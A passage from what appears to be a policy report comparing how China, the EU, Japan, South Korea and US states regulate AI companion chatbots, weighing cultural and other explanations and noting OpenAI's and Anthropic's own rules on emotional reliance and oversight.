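| EU AI Act (in stages from 2025) | None, apart from the ban on harmful manipulation | None | Ban on exploiting weaknesses due to age | Everyone, unless obvious | Power to override and stop high-risk systems |
| South Korea (January 2026) | None | None | None | Users of generative or high-impact AI | Supervision of high-impact systems |
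| Japan (2025) | None | None | None | None | None |

### Whether culture explains the differences

Culture could explain these laws. Societies comfortable with AI companions would see attachment as the main danger and regulate it, while societies that see AI as a tool would worry about losing control of it. Xin makes a related argument, that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how far a relationship goes, stepping in only at extremes such as suicide. Chinese law, in Xin's account, treats users as vulnerable people who belong to families and communities, which is why it brings in guardians and emergency contacts.

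China and the European Union fit the explanation, but the others do not. Japan, the country with the strongest reputation for welcoming robots as companions, has no specific rules on attachment, and South Korea regulates disclosure and supervision. The explanation predicts that California and New York would have rules on control, but they have some of the strictest rules on attachment. Folk's comparison with China suggests that Japan was never very companion-friendly, which could account for its lack of attachment rules but not for the American laws.

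Xin's contrast was also more accurate for China's draft and the first American laws than it is for the current rules. New York has since banned flattery of minors, and California now requires operators to alert parents. China dropped the human takeover requirement and the ban on imitating elderly users' relatives. Neither country's culture can have changed much in those months, so pressure from companies, campaigners and bereaved families is a more likely cause.

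Publicised deaths explain the timing of these rules better than culture does. Families in the United States have blamed chatbots for several suicides, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited such incidents in explaining why the state passed its 2025 law. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy circles frequently cited the case of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a character on Character.AI, although China had had no similarly publicised incident. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also write that reports of extreme incidents sped up regulation. The same few American deaths thus influenced lawmakers in both countries, but they cannot explain Italy's order of February 2023, which came before the Florida case.

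The size of the market may explain why China and the United States acted before Japan. Beijing Review reports that 722 million people in China use AI apps each month, and Xin cites an American survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Chinese officials also had a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in China, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua. Market size does not determine what form the rules take, such as a two-hour reminder or a right to sue.

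China's earlier restrictions on video games explain more of the draft's content. Singer and Sheehan say the draft is the first to apply China's anti-addiction tools to AI. Those tools already included strict time limits on minors' gaming and a special phone mode for minors. A government that already had them would probably use them again, whatever its citizens thought of robots. But limits on gaming do not automatically lead to similar limits on AI. South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. for about a decade, until the start of 2022, and its AI law has nothing similar for chatbots.

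Government style mainly explains how countries enforce their rules. China's regulators demand safety assessments and can suspend a service. California relies largely on lawsuits by injured users, and New York on its attorney general. Government style may also explain why most American restrictions protect only minors, while China's reminders also cover adults. Xin notes that American courts have treated computer code as speech and given some protection to platforms' choices about what to show people, which makes it harder for legislators to regulate how a chatbot talks. California's first bill shows that some legislators did want to protect adults from designs that encourage overuse.

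Nobody can measure how much culture contributes to these laws, because there are only a few places to compare and several causes could each produce similar laws. Culture most plausibly affects what lawmakers count as harm. Xin emphasises that China's rules treat damage to a user's real relationships as a harm in itself, and an interdependent view of the self might lead lawmakers to do this. But the California committee also mentioned effects on real-world relationships, and New York's new law forbids chatbots from encouraging minors to isolate themselves.

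### Control in Chinese policy

Comparing China's companion rules with the EU's AI Act exaggerates the contrast, because other Chinese policies also address human control over AI. Since 2021, Chinese data protection law has let people refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a company made it by automated means alone, and European law provides a similar right. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, lists dependence on humanlike AI among its risks and guarding against loss of control among its principles. The draft companion rules also mentioned preventing "abuse and loss of control", but the final version dropped the phrase, which in that context may only have meant services getting out of hand.

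The Chinese state also promotes the products it restricts. A 2025 State Council policy called for faster development of AI applications that provide companionship, according to a 2026 article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal. The companion rules encourage uses in child care and support for the elderly. This resembles the Japanese government's promotion of care robots and suggests that regulators wanted a companion industry they could manage.

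### What developers ask of their own models

Chatbot companies also set rules for their products. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, under which a model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even if the user sees it as a companion. That December it added principles for users under 18. On control, the Model Spec gives OpenAI's rules the highest priority, followed by instructions from companies that build on its models, then the user's.

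Anthropic, an American company, published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Claude should also not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development.

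Neither company wrote separate rules on emotional reliance or oversight for different countries. OpenAI's rules vary by age, and both companies let businesses adapt a model's persona to their own product. Differences between countries come mainly from the law and from which products people can get. Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China, where people use domestic products under the rules of July 2026.

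Rathi and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o's hedging suggest that a single policy can have different effects in different languages. A rule against encouraging reliance could work in one language and fail in another. To find out, a company would have to test the same emotional conversations in each language and publish the results.
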